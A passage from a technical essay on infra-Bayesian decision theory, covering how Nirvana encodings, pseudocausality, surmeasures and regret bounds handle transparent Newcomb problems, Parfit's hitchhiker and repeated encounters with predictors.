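| Always two-box | 0 (contradiction) | 0 (contradiction) | 0 (contradiction) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

In the encoding, every policy's worst case involves an empty box. In reality, "one-box only if full" and "always one-box" both win the million, while "always two-box" wins $1,000. But the encoding ranks "one-box only if full" equal to "always two-box", and "always one-box" below both.

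To see why, take an agent that would one-box only if the box were full. Murphy hard-codes the prediction that it will always two-box. Omega therefore leaves the box empty, and the agent sees an empty box and takes both boxes, as Omega predicted. The prediction is wrong about what the agent would do with a full box, but the agent never gets a full box, so it never contradicts the prediction. Raising the value of Nirvana doesn't help, even to infinity, because the agent has no chance of reaching it.

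The agent's actual loss still never exceeds the worst case, but this guarantee is too weak to distinguish a policy that wins a million from one that wins a thousand.

An agent that happened to break the tie in favour of one-boxing would do well, but almost any other consideration can break it the wrong way. Suppose the agent gives 99% of its prior weight to the encoding and 1% to an ordinary world in which a fair coin decides whether the box is full. Under the encoding, always two-boxing and one-boxing only if full are both worth $1,000. In the ordinary world, they are worth $501,000 and $500,500 on average. The weighted totals are $6,000 for always two-boxing and $5,995 for one-boxing only if full, so the agent always two-boxes. If it had valued the policies correctly under the main hypothesis, the weighted total for one-boxing only if full would have been about $995,000.

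### Pseudocausality

The property that the full-box version lacks is called pseudocausality. Let supp(νπ) be the set of histories that have a positive probability when an agent with policy π faces the problem ν. Let C(π) be the set of histories in which every action is the one π would take, whatever the observations are. A problem ν is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that

every policy π with supp(νπ) ⊆ C(π*) is also optimal.

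Pseudocausality requires that if an agent with policy π never does anything that the optimal policy π* would not have done, then π is as good as π*. It fails if a worse policy differs from π* only in situations that the worse policy never reaches.

The full-box version has two optimal policies, and both fail the test:

- An agent that one-boxes only if the box is empty sees an empty box, takes one box and gets nothing. An agent that always one-boxes would have done the same with an empty box, but its policy wins the million.
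- An agent that always two-boxes sees an empty box, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. An agent that one-boxes only if the box is full would also have done the same, and it too wins the million.

In the empty-box version, the only optimal policy is to one-box if the box is empty and two-box if it is full. Each of the other three policies leads the agent either to one-box on a full box or to two-box on an empty one, neither of which the optimal policy would do. The empty-box version is therefore pseudocausal.

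The definition fits the encoding closely. If Nirvana has infinite value, Murphy can use the prediction ρ against an agent with policy π only if the agent never contradicts it. That is the condition supp(νρ) ⊆ C(π), and the agent then gets what an agent with policy ρ would have got. The value of π in the encoding is therefore

V(π) = min {E_νρ[U] : supp(νρ) ⊆ C(π)}.

One of the predictions Murphy can use is π itself, so V(π) is at most the real value of π. In a pseudocausal problem, every prediction Murphy can use against π* is an optimal policy, so V(π*) equals the best value obtainable in the real problem. Any policy that maximizes V must then be optimal for ν. Without pseudocausality, Murphy can use a suboptimal prediction against each optimal policy, so the encoding gives each one less than its real value.

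When the encoding uses the zero measure instead of infinite Nirvana, the corresponding theorem is about repeated play. If the problem is pseudocausal, the lowest loss available in the encoding converges to the lowest loss available in ν as the agent discounts later rounds less and less.

### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy also classify hypotheses in this way. Recall that a hypothesis Θ maps each policy π to a set Θ(π) of distributions over histories. Leaving aside some technical conditions, they distinguish three types:

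- A **causal** hypothesis comes from a set of ordinary environments. Θ(π) contains the distributions that π generates in those environments, so only the agent's actions affect what it observes.
- A **pseudocausal** hypothesis satisfies a weaker condition. If a distribution in Θ(π) gives positive probability only to histories that another policy π′ could also have produced, then Θ(π′) must contain that distribution too.
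- An **acausal** hypothesis may depend on the whole policy in any way.

Every causal hypothesis without Nirvana is also pseudocausal. Conversely, adding Nirvana can turn any pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one without changing how the agent ranks its policies, if the reward for Nirvana is large enough. This is why a set of ordinary environments can represent the opaque-box problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging.

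The full-box version begins as an acausal hypothesis that assigns each policy a single distribution. Under "one-box only if full", the box is certain to be full and the agent gets $1,000,000, while under "always two-box", it is certain to be empty and the agent gets $1,000. But an agent following "one-box only if full" could also have seen an empty box and taken both, so a pseudocausal hypothesis has to include that outcome for this policy. The policy's worst case then drops from $1,000,000 to $1,000, as in the encoding.

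Appel later described the three types by what the hidden state of the world has to contain. For a causal hypothesis, the state can be a rule that gives an observation in response to each action. For an acausal hypothesis, it contains the agent's policy and a "destiny", a complete history fixed in advance. A pseudocausal hypothesis needs only the destiny. The agent influences the world by acting against bad destinies, which makes them inconsistent, so Murphy can't use them.

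Each version of the transparent problem has three possible destinies.

| Empty-box version | Full-box version |
|---|---|
| Full box, one-box, $1,000,000 | Full box, one-box, $1,000,000 |
| Full box, two-box, $1,001,000 | Empty box, one-box, $0 |
| Empty box, two-box, $1,000 | Empty box, two-box, $1,000 |

In the empty-box version, only one destiny has an empty box, and the agent can eliminate it by being ready to one-box when it sees an empty box. In the full-box version, two destinies have an empty box. The agent can eliminate either but not both, because it has to one-box or two-box when it sees an empty box, so Murphy can always give it one.

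Whether an exact predictor causes trouble therefore depends on the sacrifice the agent has to make. According to Appel, perfect predictors cause trouble when the agent has to accept a worse result in a good situation to make that situation possible, but not when it accepts a worse result in a bad situation to prevent that situation from arising. Leaving $1,000 behind when the million is in plain view is a sacrifice of the first kind.

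### Parfit's hitchhiker and the fairness test

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure in a more realistic setting. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver comes by. The driver can predict the agent's behaviour and will take it to the city only if the agent will pay $100 on arrival. Once in the city, the agent gains nothing by paying.

Appel assigns a value of 0.4 to surviving and paying, 0.5 to surviving without paying, and 0 to dying. If the driver predicts perfectly, an agent that would pay gets 0.4 and an agent that would refuse gets 0. The encoding gives these values instead.

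| Agent's policy | Paying hard-coded | Refusing hard-coded | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.4 | 0 (dies in the desert) | 0 |
| Refuse | Nirvana | 0 (dies in the desert) | 0 |

The problem is not pseudocausal, because an agent that would refuse to pay dies before it gets the chance to refuse. Everything it does before then is what an agent that would pay would also have done.

A reader suggested that once the agent reaches the city, the environment in which the driver expects a refusal is impossible, so perhaps it should count as Nirvana. Appel replied that it does not, because only an action against the prediction counts as a contradiction. If an observation rules out an environment, the ordinary update applies. The environment keeps no probability mass, and its constant is the utility the agent would have had in the desert, which is 0.

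The worst case is therefore still 0 for both actions. This hypothesis guarantees the agent 0 whatever happens in the city, so its P (the factor by which the update multiplies a hypothesis's weight) is 0 and it drops out of the prior. The agent then decides by its other hypotheses. If the driver has already done his part under those hypotheses, the agent keeps its money. A driver who predicts exactly would have foreseen this and left the agent in the desert.

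Appel proposed an informal fairness test for problems like these. Under this test, a problem is fair if an agent that Omega mispredicts would have a good chance of reaching the situation where it could prove the prediction wrong. The table applies the test to an agent with the best policy for each problem.

| Problem | False prediction | Chance of exposing it |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, opaque box | The agent will two-box | 100% |
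| Counterfactual mugging | The agent will refuse to pay | 50% |
| XOR blackmail | The agent will pay | 99% |
| Transparent boxes, empty-box version | The agent will two-box if the box is empty | 100% |
| Transparent boxes, full-box version | The agent will always two-box | 0% |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | The agent will refuse to pay | 0% |

As before, any chance above zero is enough if Nirvana is infinite, but a finite Nirvana requires a larger chance. Appel showed this with a driver who is right only 99% of the time, so even an agent he expects to refuse has a 1% chance of reaching the city. If Nirvana is worth 100, the worst cases are 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 for paying and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for refusing, which are the correct values. If Nirvana is worth only 1, Murphy does better against a payer by predicting a refusal, and the value of paying falls to 0.01. The agent still narrowly prefers paying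 to refusing, but it undervalues paying so much that it would give up 0.396 for another way out of the desert worth 0.02.

Appel later turned the test into an inequality, for an agent that discounts future rewards and counts Nirvana as a reward of 1 at every later step:

r × D ≤ N.

Here r is the largest ordinary reward per step. D measures how far the results of the false prediction are from the nearest results that a correct prediction could produce, with early differences counting more than late ones. N is the probability that the agent exposes the false prediction, discounted by how long this takes. If the inequality holds for every pair of true and predicted policies as the agent becomes more and more patient, the encoding's error in the value of any policy shrinks to zero. In the full-box version, an agent that one-boxes only if the box is full has no chance of exposing the prediction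 that it will always two-box, so N is 0. D is close to 1 because a full box and an empty one look different from the first observation onward, so the inequality fails however small the rewards are.

### Whether the problem is unfair

The name "fairness test" suggests that problems which fail it make unreasonable demands. That is partly right if the agent has to learn how Omega works. In the full-box version, an agent that always two-boxes sees only empty boxes, just as it would in a world where nobody ever fills the box, so it has no evidence that its plan for a full box matters. If it changed that plan and then found the box full, its record of actions and observations still would not include the change of plan that caused this.

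The charge is much weaker as an objection to the problem itself. The test depends on what would happen if Omega made a false prediction, but the problem stipulates that it never does. The encoding replaces a predictor that is never wrong with one that the agent never proves wrong. The two are equivalent in the opaque-box problem, where the agent exposes any false prediction at once. In the full-box version, some false predictions go unexposed, and Murphy chooses predictions that the real Omega would never make.

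The failure also matters by the theory's own standard, because Appel and Kosoy set out to reproduce updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends one-boxing when the box is full and paying the driver. Functional decision theory recommends the same. The hitchhiker problem also resembles ordinary situations, since people often help others only if they expect to be repaid later.

The encoding makes the agent indifferent about what to do with a full box, because the agent wrongly concludes that it cannot count on getting one. This indifference does not support the causal theorist's view that taking both boxes is right because the million is already there.

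Infra-Bayesianism can give the right answer if the agent keeps the acausal hypothesis instead of translating it into ordinary environments. Each policy in the full-box version then has its real payoff, and the agent chooses one of the two that win the million. Appel and Kosoy prove more generally that, given a set of policy-dependent environments (with a technical condition that limits the influence of choices in the distant future), the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set. If the set contains only one such environment, the agent's choice is exactly UDT's. The error therefore comes from the translation, not from the maximin rule.

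The drawback of keeping the acausal hypothesis is that a model that unfolds step by step has to include the agent's policy in its hidden state, and the agent has to update the starting state on its own policy before it can work out what will happen. Appel pointed out that models without this feature are much more restricted, so researchers have a better chance of finding practical algorithms for them. He also admitted that analysing the puzzles this way is "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis.

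One commenter thought the failure showed that the theory was missing something. In his view, it selects actions that do well across a probability distribution, when it should identify what logically causes the agent's program to succeed. He expected that progress on transparent boxes would require some account of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what the agent already knows but that it has not worked out. A defender replied that infra-Bayesian hypotheses do reflect the structure of such problems, so an agent can learn them faster than by blind trial and error. But the defender granted that the criticism was partly right, because the theory requires beliefs to take a form that an agent can learn, rather than giving the agent a system of logical relationships.

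That requirement is a good reason to study pseudocausal hypotheses, but it doesn't make two-boxing on a full box any better for an agent that knows how Omega works. An agent that has been told the rules and has good reason to believe them should one-box, and an encoding that makes it indifferent leaves out information the agent had.

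## Transparent boxes with a fallible predictor, and other repairs

The encoding fails in the full-box version because an agent that one-boxes only if the box is full can never expose the false prediction that it would two-box. Some repairs give the agent a chance to expose this prediction, and others rule it out directly.

### An Omega that sometimes fills the box anyway

Suppose Omega still fills the box for every agent that would one-box on seeing it full, but also fills it with probability ε for an agent that would two-box. A two-boxer can then leave with $1,001,000, so we rescale the losses to run from 0 for $1,001,000 to 1 for $0. The loss is a = 1/1,001 (about 0.001) for $1,000,000 and b = 1,000/1,001 (about 0.999) for $1,000.

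One-boxing on a full box is the better policy when ε is below 0.999. With ε = 0.01, it yields $1,000,000 every time, while always two-boxing yields an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. CDT and EDT agents both take the extra $1,000 when they see a full box, so they average $11,000 at best.

The encoding gives these losses for a single episode with ε = 0.01.

| Agent's policy | "Always one-box" hard-coded | "Only if full" hard-coded | "Only if empty" hard-coded | "Always two-box" hard-coded | Worst case | Real loss |
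|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| One-box only if full | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.001 |
| One-box only if empty | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Always two-box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

If Murphy falsely predicts that the agent will always two-box, Omega now fills the box 1% of the time. An agent that one-boxes only if the box is full contradicts the prediction in those cases, which removes 1% of the probability mass and lowers the expected loss from 0.999 to 0.989. But always two-boxing still has the same expected loss as this policy, because a two-boxer who finds the box full gets the top payment, which lowers the expected loss as much as a contradiction does.

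If Nirvana is infinitely good, there is no tie. Any positive ε gives the agent some chance of Nirvana under the false prediction, so Murphy has to predict correctly, and the agent one-boxes on a full box even in a single episode.

However, only some kinds of mistake by Omega help. Suppose Omega sometimes leaves the box empty for an agent that would one-box, but never fills it for one that would two-box. The false prediction of two-boxing then still guarantees an empty box, so the agent has no chance to show that the prediction is false. Similarly, a driver who occasionally picks up people who won't pay helps the hitchhiker, but one who occasionally drives past people who would pay does not.

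### Playing many times

Repetition breaks the tie without infinite rewards. Suppose the agent plays n episodes, Murphy can choose a new prediction each time, and the agent cares about its mean loss per episode. A contradiction in any episode removes the entire history, including the episodes already played.

The worst case for an agent that one-boxes only if the box is full can be calculated from these definitions. Only one false prediction hurts this agent, namely that it will always two-box. If Murphy uses it in m episodes, the agent avoids a contradiction only if the box is empty in all m, which has probability (1 − ε)^m. The agent then loses b in each of those episodes and a in each of the others, so its mean loss is

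(1 − ε)^m × (mb + (n − m)a)/n.

This equals the real loss, a, when m = 0, and (1 − ε)b when m = n = 1, as in the table. Murphy chooses the m that maximizes it. The results for ε = 0.01 are as follows.

| Episodes | Murphy's best number of false predictions | Worst-case mean loss, one-box only if full | Worst-case mean loss, always two-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.903 | 0.989 |
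| 100 | 99 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 0.037 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 0.004 | 0.989 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.989 |

Always two-boxing does no better with more episodes, because Murphy can correctly predict it in every episode without risking a contradiction. One-boxing only if the box is full is already ahead with two episodes, at 0.979 against 0.989 for always two-boxing (lower is better).

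Each false prediction adds about 1/n to the mean loss but also multiplies that loss by 1 − ε. After roughly 1/ε false predictions, another one would remove as much loss as it adds, so Murphy stops there. Murphy therefore damages only about 1/ε episodes however long the game lasts, and their share of the average shrinks as n grows. When n is well above 1/ε, the worst case is roughly 0.37/(εn) until it approaches a. The number of episodes needed for a given worst case is therefore proportional to 1/ε. For example, a worst case of about 0.037 takes 1,000 episodes for ε = 0.01 and 10,000 for ε = 0.001.

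Murphy stops making false predictions altogether only when there are many more episodes. An agent that gets $1,000,000 in every episode is only $1,000 per episode short of the maximum, so a contradiction adds little to its total, while one false prediction costs it $999,000. For ε = 0.01, even a single false prediction benefits Murphy unless there are at least 98,901 episodes. The agent therefore needs far fewer episodes to choose well than to estimate its own prospects accurately.

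Repetition also requires a known positive lower bound on ε. If the agent knows only that ε is above zero and has Knightian uncertainty about its value, Murphy can make ε so small that contradictions remain unlikely however many episodes there are. If the agent knows that ε is at least 0.001, Murphy can't do better than the 0.037 after 10,000 episodes.

An agent can benefit from this even if it mostly believes that Omega is exact. In the earlier example where the prior broke the tie the wrong way, a 1% weight on a world where a coin decides whether the box is full gave two-boxing a $5 advantage. Under the hypothesis with ε = 0.01, the policy of one-boxing only if the box is full is worth about $964,000 per episode over 1,000 episodes, while always two-boxing is worth $11,000. A prior weight of about 1 in 190,000 on this hypothesis would cancel the $5 advantage.

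This is a convincing repair for an agent that meets Omega often, because hardly anyone should be certain that a predictor never fills the box by mistake. The two policies still rank equally under the hypothesis that Omega is exact. But an agent that one-boxes on a full box finds the box full every time whether ε is 0.01 or 0, so wrongly believing that Omega is fallible doesn't reduce its payoff. A hitchhiker who will be stranded only once can't rely on repetition.

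### The convergence theorem

The noisy problem is pseudocausal because an agent that always two-boxes sometimes takes both boxes when the million is there, which the optimal policies never do. A theorem guarantees that repeating any pseudocausal problem ν makes the encoding accurate.

Let L* be the lowest expected loss available in one episode of ν. The agent multiplies the loss in episode k by γ^k and scales the total so that a loss of 1 in every episode forever counts as 1. The theorem states that the lowest worst-case loss in the encoding converges to L* as γ approaches 1, and that if a family of policies, one for each γ, becomes optimal in the encoding in this limit, it also becomes optimal in the real problem.

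The proof compares the harm of each false prediction with the mass it puts at risk:

1. Murphy can always predict correctly, so a policy's loss in the encoding is at least its real loss. The lowest loss in the encoding is therefore at least L*.
2. Suppose the agent follows π*, the optimal policy from the definition of pseudocausality, in every episode. If one of Murphy's predictions carries no risk of contradiction, pseudocausality implies that the predicted policy is optimal too, so the agent's expected loss in that episode is L*. Any choice that makes the expected loss higher than L* must therefore remove some mass.
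3. Only finitely many of Murphy's choices within an episode matter. Among the harmful ones, let s be the largest mass that can survive, which is less than 1. After m harmful choices, the surviving mass is at most s^m, and so is the total loss.
4. Discounting gives another limit. Even if the m harmful episodes come first and each costs the full 1, the total is at most 1 − γ^m + γ^m L*.
5. If m is large, s^m is close to zero. If m is small, the limit in step 4 is close to L* once γ is close to 1. Murphy therefore cannot keep the loss above L* in the limit.

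The second part of the theorem follows from step 1. If a family's loss in the encoding approaches L*, its real loss, which cannot be higher, must approach L* too.

In the noisy problem, s is 1 − ε, which approaches 1 as Omega becomes more accurate, so convergence slows. If Omega is exact, a harmful prediction can leave all of the mass in place, and step 2 fails.

Repetition also reduces the small error in counterfactual mugging with a coin that lands heads 49% of the time. In a single episode, the encoding gives a payer a loss of 0.505 instead of 0.49. Over two episodes, the mean loss falls to about 0.494. Murphy's best strategy is now to predict correctly in the first episode and to make a false prediction in the second only if the first toss landed tails. If it landed heads, the agent has already lost $100, and a contradiction would erase that loss.

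### Making Nirvana worth more

For an agent that plays only once, one can raise the value of Nirvana relative to ordinary rewards. Appel worked out how much is enough when each policy leads to a set of probability distributions. Let Nirvana be worth 1 and ordinary utilities lie between 0 and x. Suppose Omega predicts π, the agent really has policy π′, and μ is a distribution over histories that the prediction could lead to. The condition is

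μ(histories that π′ would contradict) ≥ x × min_{ν∈Θ(π′)} d(μ, ν),

where Θ(π′) is the set of distributions that a correct prediction could lead to and d is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this holds for every π, π′ and μ, the encoding gives every policy its correct value.

This is the inequality r × D ≤ N from the fairness test, without the discounting. In the noisy problem, the false prediction that the agent will always two-box has a 1% chance of being exposed. It leads only to histories with two-boxing, while a correct prediction leads to a full box and one-boxing, so the distance is 1. The condition therefore requires x ≤ 0.01, so Nirvana must be worth at least 100 times the largest payment, or about $100 million.

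The false prediction then gives the agent 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $100,100,000 = $1,001,990. That is more than the $1,000,000 from a correct prediction, so Murphy predicts correctly. In general, Nirvana has to be worth about 1/ε times the largest payment, and no finite value is enough for an exact Omega.

A more valuable Nirvana also strengthens the agent's tendency to defy predictions about itself. In the opaque-box problem, an agent that is too sure it will one-box takes both boxes. If Nirvana is worth $1,001,000, this happens only when the agent's probability of one-boxing is above 0.999, but if Nirvana is worth $100,100,000, the threshold falls to about 0.503. Appel accepts this tradeoff to cover more decision problems.

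### Exploration by the agent

Appel and Kosoy also considered an agent with a deterministic intention for each observation and a random "exploration coin" that occasionally makes it take the opposite action. Omega predicts the intentions and knows how the coin will land, so when the coin will reverse the agent's action, Omega reverses its usual decision about the box. The agent reaches Nirvana if its intention for what it actually sees differs from the one Omega predicted.

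Suppose the agent intends to one-box only if the box is full, but Murphy predicts that it always intends to two-box. Omega then usually leaves the box empty. But when the coin reverses the agent's choice, Omega expects the agent to take one box, so it fills the box. The agent sees the million and intends to take one box. This intention contradicts Murphy's prediction, even though the coin makes the agent take both.

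Here are the real payoffs if the coin reverses the agent's action 1% of the time.

| Intention | No reversal (99%) | Reversal (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | Full, takes one, $1,000,000 | Empty, takes both, $1,000 | $990,010 |
| One-box only if full | Full, takes one, $1,000,000 | Empty, takes one, $0 | $990,000 |
| One-box only if empty | Empty, takes one, $0 | Full, takes one, $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
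| Always two-box | Empty, takes both, $1,000 | Full, takes one, $1,000,000 | $10,990 |

The agent has some chance of seeing a full box and some chance of seeing an empty one, whatever intentions Murphy predicts, so it can expose any false prediction. With infinite Nirvana, the encoding therefore gives all four intentions their real values, and the agent intends to one-box whatever it sees. With a finite Nirvana of the ordinary size, a false prediction still goes undetected 99% of the time, so the agent needs many episodes here too.

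Exploration fails if Omega fills the box based only on the agent's intentions, because Omega then leaves the box empty for a predicted two-boxer however the coin lands. The coin might make the agent take one box instead of two, but the agent has already seen an empty box, and nothing it does there can reveal what it intended to do with a full one. Omega could fix this without reading the agent's coin by running a copy of the agent with an independent coin and filling the box whenever the copy one-boxes on a full box. A predicted two-boxer would then find the box full 1% of the time.

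So exploration helps only because Omega responds to it, which makes it another way of introducing noise. It also has a cost that Omega's own mistakes do not. In the example, the best intention earns $9,990 less per episode than one-boxing with an exact Omega and no coin, and more frequent exploration would cost more. If the original Omega ignores the coin, the agent changes its behaviour without gaining any chance of proving Omega wrong.

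### Outcomes that are possible but have probability zero

Another approach is to treat an exact Omega as the limit of fallible ones. Suppose Nirvana is infinitely good, and the agent one-boxes only if the box is full. If Omega falsely predicts that the agent will always two-box, the agent's expected reward is infinite for every positive ε, however small, but $1,000 at ε = 0.

This drop is a problem for an agent that knows only that ε is small and positive. The theory requires closed sets of environments, so the agent's set has to include the limit at ε = 0. Murphy can then choose the limit, where the false prediction carries no risk of Nirvana.

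Appel and Kosoy solve this by recording which outcomes are possible as well as how probable they are. A surmeasure is a measure that also labels each history ending in Nirvana as possible or impossible. Any such history with positive probability must be labelled possible. One with probability zero may also be labelled possible, in which case they write its probability as 0⁺ to distinguish it from an ordinary zero. A survironment is an environment that can contain 0⁺ outcomes.

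As ε shrinks to zero, the agent's chance of exposing the false prediction now becomes 0⁺ rather than 0. Appel and Kosoy stipulate that even a 0⁺ chance of Nirvana has infinite value, so Murphy avoids it. In the full-box version, every false prediction carries at least this chance, so Murphy has to predict correctly and all four policies get their real payoffs.

The definition becomes less arbitrary when we consider which measures should count as close. Appel and Kosoy define the distance between two measures as the larger of their ordinary distance and γ^t, where t is the length of the shortest history ending in Nirvana that is possible under one measure and impossible under the other. Under this distance, environments where the agent can expose the false prediction never approach an environment where it can't, however small ε becomes. Appel and Kosoy prove that adding the missing limits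 under this distance gives exactly the surmeasures.

Adding ordinary Nirvana outcomes can provably turn any pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one. Similarly, adding Nirvana outcomes with the 0⁺ label turns any acausal hypothesis into one that a set of survironments can represent. In both cases, removing Nirvana gives back the original hypothesis.

Both theorems assume that choices in the distant future have little influence on the present. In repeated Newcomb's problem, for example, they cover an Omega that fills the box if it predicts that the agent will one-box in each of the next 100 rounds, but not one that fills it only if the agent will one-box forever. In the second case, a plan to two-box in a single round, however distant, would leave the box empty today.

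Surmeasures solve the problem of representing an exact Omega as a set of environments. They don't provide an independent reason to one-box, because the 0⁺ label excludes false predictions by stipulation. That is reasonable when Omega is infallible by definition in the puzzle. The greater drawback is that the method depends on an infinite reward. A 0⁺ chance of a finite Nirvana adds nothing to expected utility, and repeating the game doesn't help, because no mass disappears in any episode.

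### Keeping the policy in the hypothesis

An agent can avoid these repairs by keeping the acausal hypothesis, which pairs each policy with the history it leads to. Appel showed that translating such a hypothesis into a pseudocausal one deletes the policy from each pair and keeps only the history.

The infra-Bayesian update also works for acausal hypotheses, so the agent still prefers to one-box after seeing the million. Suppose it would two-box if the box were empty, and it now finds the box full. If it one-boxes, its policy is to one-box only if the box is full. That policy guarantees a full box, so all of the mass remains after the observation, and one-boxing is worth $1,000,000. If it two-boxes, its policy is always to two-box, which leads to an empty box. The observation then removes all of the mass, and the constant equals the $1,000 the agent would have received had the box been empty.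 Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000, even though the agent can see $1,001,000 in the boxes.

The calculation treats two-boxing as incompatible with seeing the million, because an exact Omega never shows the million to an agent that would then take both boxes. A causal theorist will object that the million is there and that taking both boxes can't make it disappear. In the noisy version, an agent that two-boxes on seeing the million sometimes sees it but still does far worse on average than an agent that one-boxes.

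For an agent that already knows Omega's rule, the most direct repair is to keep the acausal hypothesis. This gives the right answer in a single episode with an exact Omega, without noise, exploration or infinite rewards. It assumes the link between policy and box, but that link is part of the puzzle, and the agent still has to work out which policy is best. The drawback is that the agent can no longer describe its situation using ordinary environments.

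## Learning from repeated encounters with a predictor

So far, the agent has known how Omega works before making its first choice. An agent that starts without this knowledge must learn from experience whether it faces a predictor, and its experiments may cost it money. Learning theory measures this cost as regret.

### Regret and learnability

Suppose the agent chooses one option in each of N rounds. An option can be a single action or a complete policy for a short episode. A hypothesis H gives each option x a credal set H(x) of distributions over outcomes. Murphy may choose a different member of the set in each round, in response to everything that has happened so far. If the agent knew H, the highest average reward it could guarantee itself per round would be

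V_H = max_x min_{P∈H(x)} E_P[r(x, y)],

where r(x, y) is the reward for option x and outcome y. The learner's regret under H is

Reg_H(N) = N × V_H − min E[r₁ + … + r_N],

where the minimum runs over all the ways Murphy can choose within H. A class of hypotheses is learnable if a single learner, without knowing which hypothesis holds, makes Reg_H(N)/N shrink to zero for every H in the class. (With discounted rewards, the limit is an ever more patient agent instead of ever more rounds.) Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, use a stricter definition, in which regret may grow no faster than N^p for some p below 1.

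If the world satisfies H, the learner's expected average reward is at least V_H − Reg_H(N)/N, so its long-run average is at least V_H. Several hypotheses in the class can be true at once, in which case the guarantee holds for each of them and the learner's long-run average is at least the highest of their values.

The agent may still fall short of the best policy for the real environment. One of Appel and Kosoy's examples is a household robot that can predict how objects move but knows only the limits of what people might do. The guarantee covers what the robot could achieve no matter how people behave within those limits. If people are helpful in a way that none of the robot's hypotheses describes, it may never take advantage of their help.

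### Iterated Newcomb

Suppose the agent plays Newcomb's problem with an opaque box in every round, and its class contains three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Contents of the opaque box | One-boxing guarantees | Two-boxing guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Full if the agent one-boxes, empty if it two-boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Coin | A fair coin decides each round | $500,000 | $501,000 |
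| Anything | No restriction | $0 | $1,000 |

One simple learner takes one box until it finds the box empty, and takes both boxes from then on. Under Predictor, it never finds an empty box and has no regret. Under Coin, it one-boxes for two rounds on average and loses $1,000 each time, so its expected regret is at most $2,000. Under Anything, the worst case is an empty box in the first round, which costs it $1,000. None of these totals grows with the number of rounds, so the class is learnable.

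Every learner with low regret on this class must learn to one-box if Predictor is true. Each round of two-boxing earns $1,000 instead of $1,000,000, so the regret is $999,000 times the number of such rounds. If a learner's regret over N rounds is at most $10 million × √N, it can two-box in at most about 10% of 10,000 rounds, or about 1% of a million rounds.

An infra-Bayesian agent with a prior over the three hypotheses is such a learner. Suppose each hypothesis has a weight of one third. The simple learner's weighted regret is at most ($0 + $2,000 + $1,000)/3 = $1,000. The agent maximizes the weighted value, so its weighted regret cannot be higher. Regret under Predictor has a weight of one third, so it is at most $3,000. A single round of two-boxing there would cost $999,000, so the agent one-boxes every time.

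The same argument applies to any learnable class with finitely many hypotheses. The agent's regret under a hypothesis is at most the weighted regret of any other learner, divided by the weight of that hypothesis. The guarantee therefore takes longer to become useful when the weight is small.

Sometimes the agent has to two-box as an experiment. If Coin is replaced with a hypothesis in which the box is always full, the agent can learn which hypothesis is true only by two-boxing, and doing so once is enough. This experiment costs $999,000 if Omega is a predictor. If the box is always full, an agent that never two-boxes forgoes $1,000 a round. When these are the only two hypotheses in the class and have equal weight, the experiment is worthwhile if there are more than 999 rounds.

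Now suppose that Omega predicts correctly only 99% of the time and the agent has the original three hypotheses. Predictor and Coin are both false, so the agent's only guarantee is the $1,000 a round from Anything. If no hypothesis in its class were true, it would have no guarantee. The simple learner one-boxes for 100 rounds on average, finds an empty box, and two-boxes forever, which earns it an average of $11,000 a round. This exceeds the guarantee, but continued one-boxing would have earned an average of $990,000 a round. The agent needs a hypothesis that allows for mistakes and a learner that does not abandon one-boxing after the first mistake.

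Classical reinforcement learners can also manage this problem, but Kosoy claims that they fail in repeated Newcomb-like games more generally. She also claims that an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches the optimal reward whenever the game is pseudocausal. The convergence theorem for repeated pseudocausal problems supports this claim for an agent that already has the right hypothesis. As she also says, infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning is a desideratum, not a concrete algorithm.

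### Learners that compare actions

In the version of Newcomb's problem that Bell and colleagues study, the opaque box contains 10 with probability p, where p is the agent's probability of one-boxing, and taking both boxes adds 5. A value-based learner, which estimates the reward from each action, can settle only on two-boxing if it keeps trying both actions.

Two-boxing is what Bell and colleagues call a ratifiable policy, one whose actions are all optimal given the policy itself. They prove that such a policy always exists, but that in some problems a learner normally cannot converge to it and so never settles on a policy.

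Death in Damascus illustrates how this can happen. Suppose Death knows the agent's probabilities but not its actual choice, and goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. Consider a learner that goes to whichever city looks safer 99% of the time and to the other 1% of the time. If it favours Damascus, Death is nearly always there, so Aleppo soon looks safer. When the learner switches to Aleppo, Death does too. The learner survives about 2% of the time while it favours either city, compared with 50% for an agent that tosses a fair coin.

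The usual definition of regret for adversarial problems leads to the same difficulty. It compares what the learner earned with what the best fixed action would have earned against the same sequence of moves by the environment. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes for N rounds finds N full boxes. If it had taken both boxes each time and the contents had stayed the same, it would have earned 5N more, so always one-boxing has a regret of 5N. A learner with low regret must therefore two-box in almost every round.

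Infra-Bayesian regret compares the learner with V_H, which accounts for how the predictor would respond to each option. One-boxing therefore has no regret if the agent's options are policies and H describes the predictor. Separately, Appel and Kosoy prefer this measure because, in some problems with several steps per episode, regret against the best fixed policy must grow exponentially with episode length.

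### How fast an agent can learn

In her thesis on imprecise bandits, Kosoy gives the example of a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema. The expected total number of trips is fixed but unknown, while the split between the two destinations can change for any reason, including the drivers' knowledge of the new timings. A hypothesis specifies the total and leaves the split to Murphy.

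Her bound requires four assumptions:

- Each hypothesis restricts only the average outcome, not the rest of the distribution.
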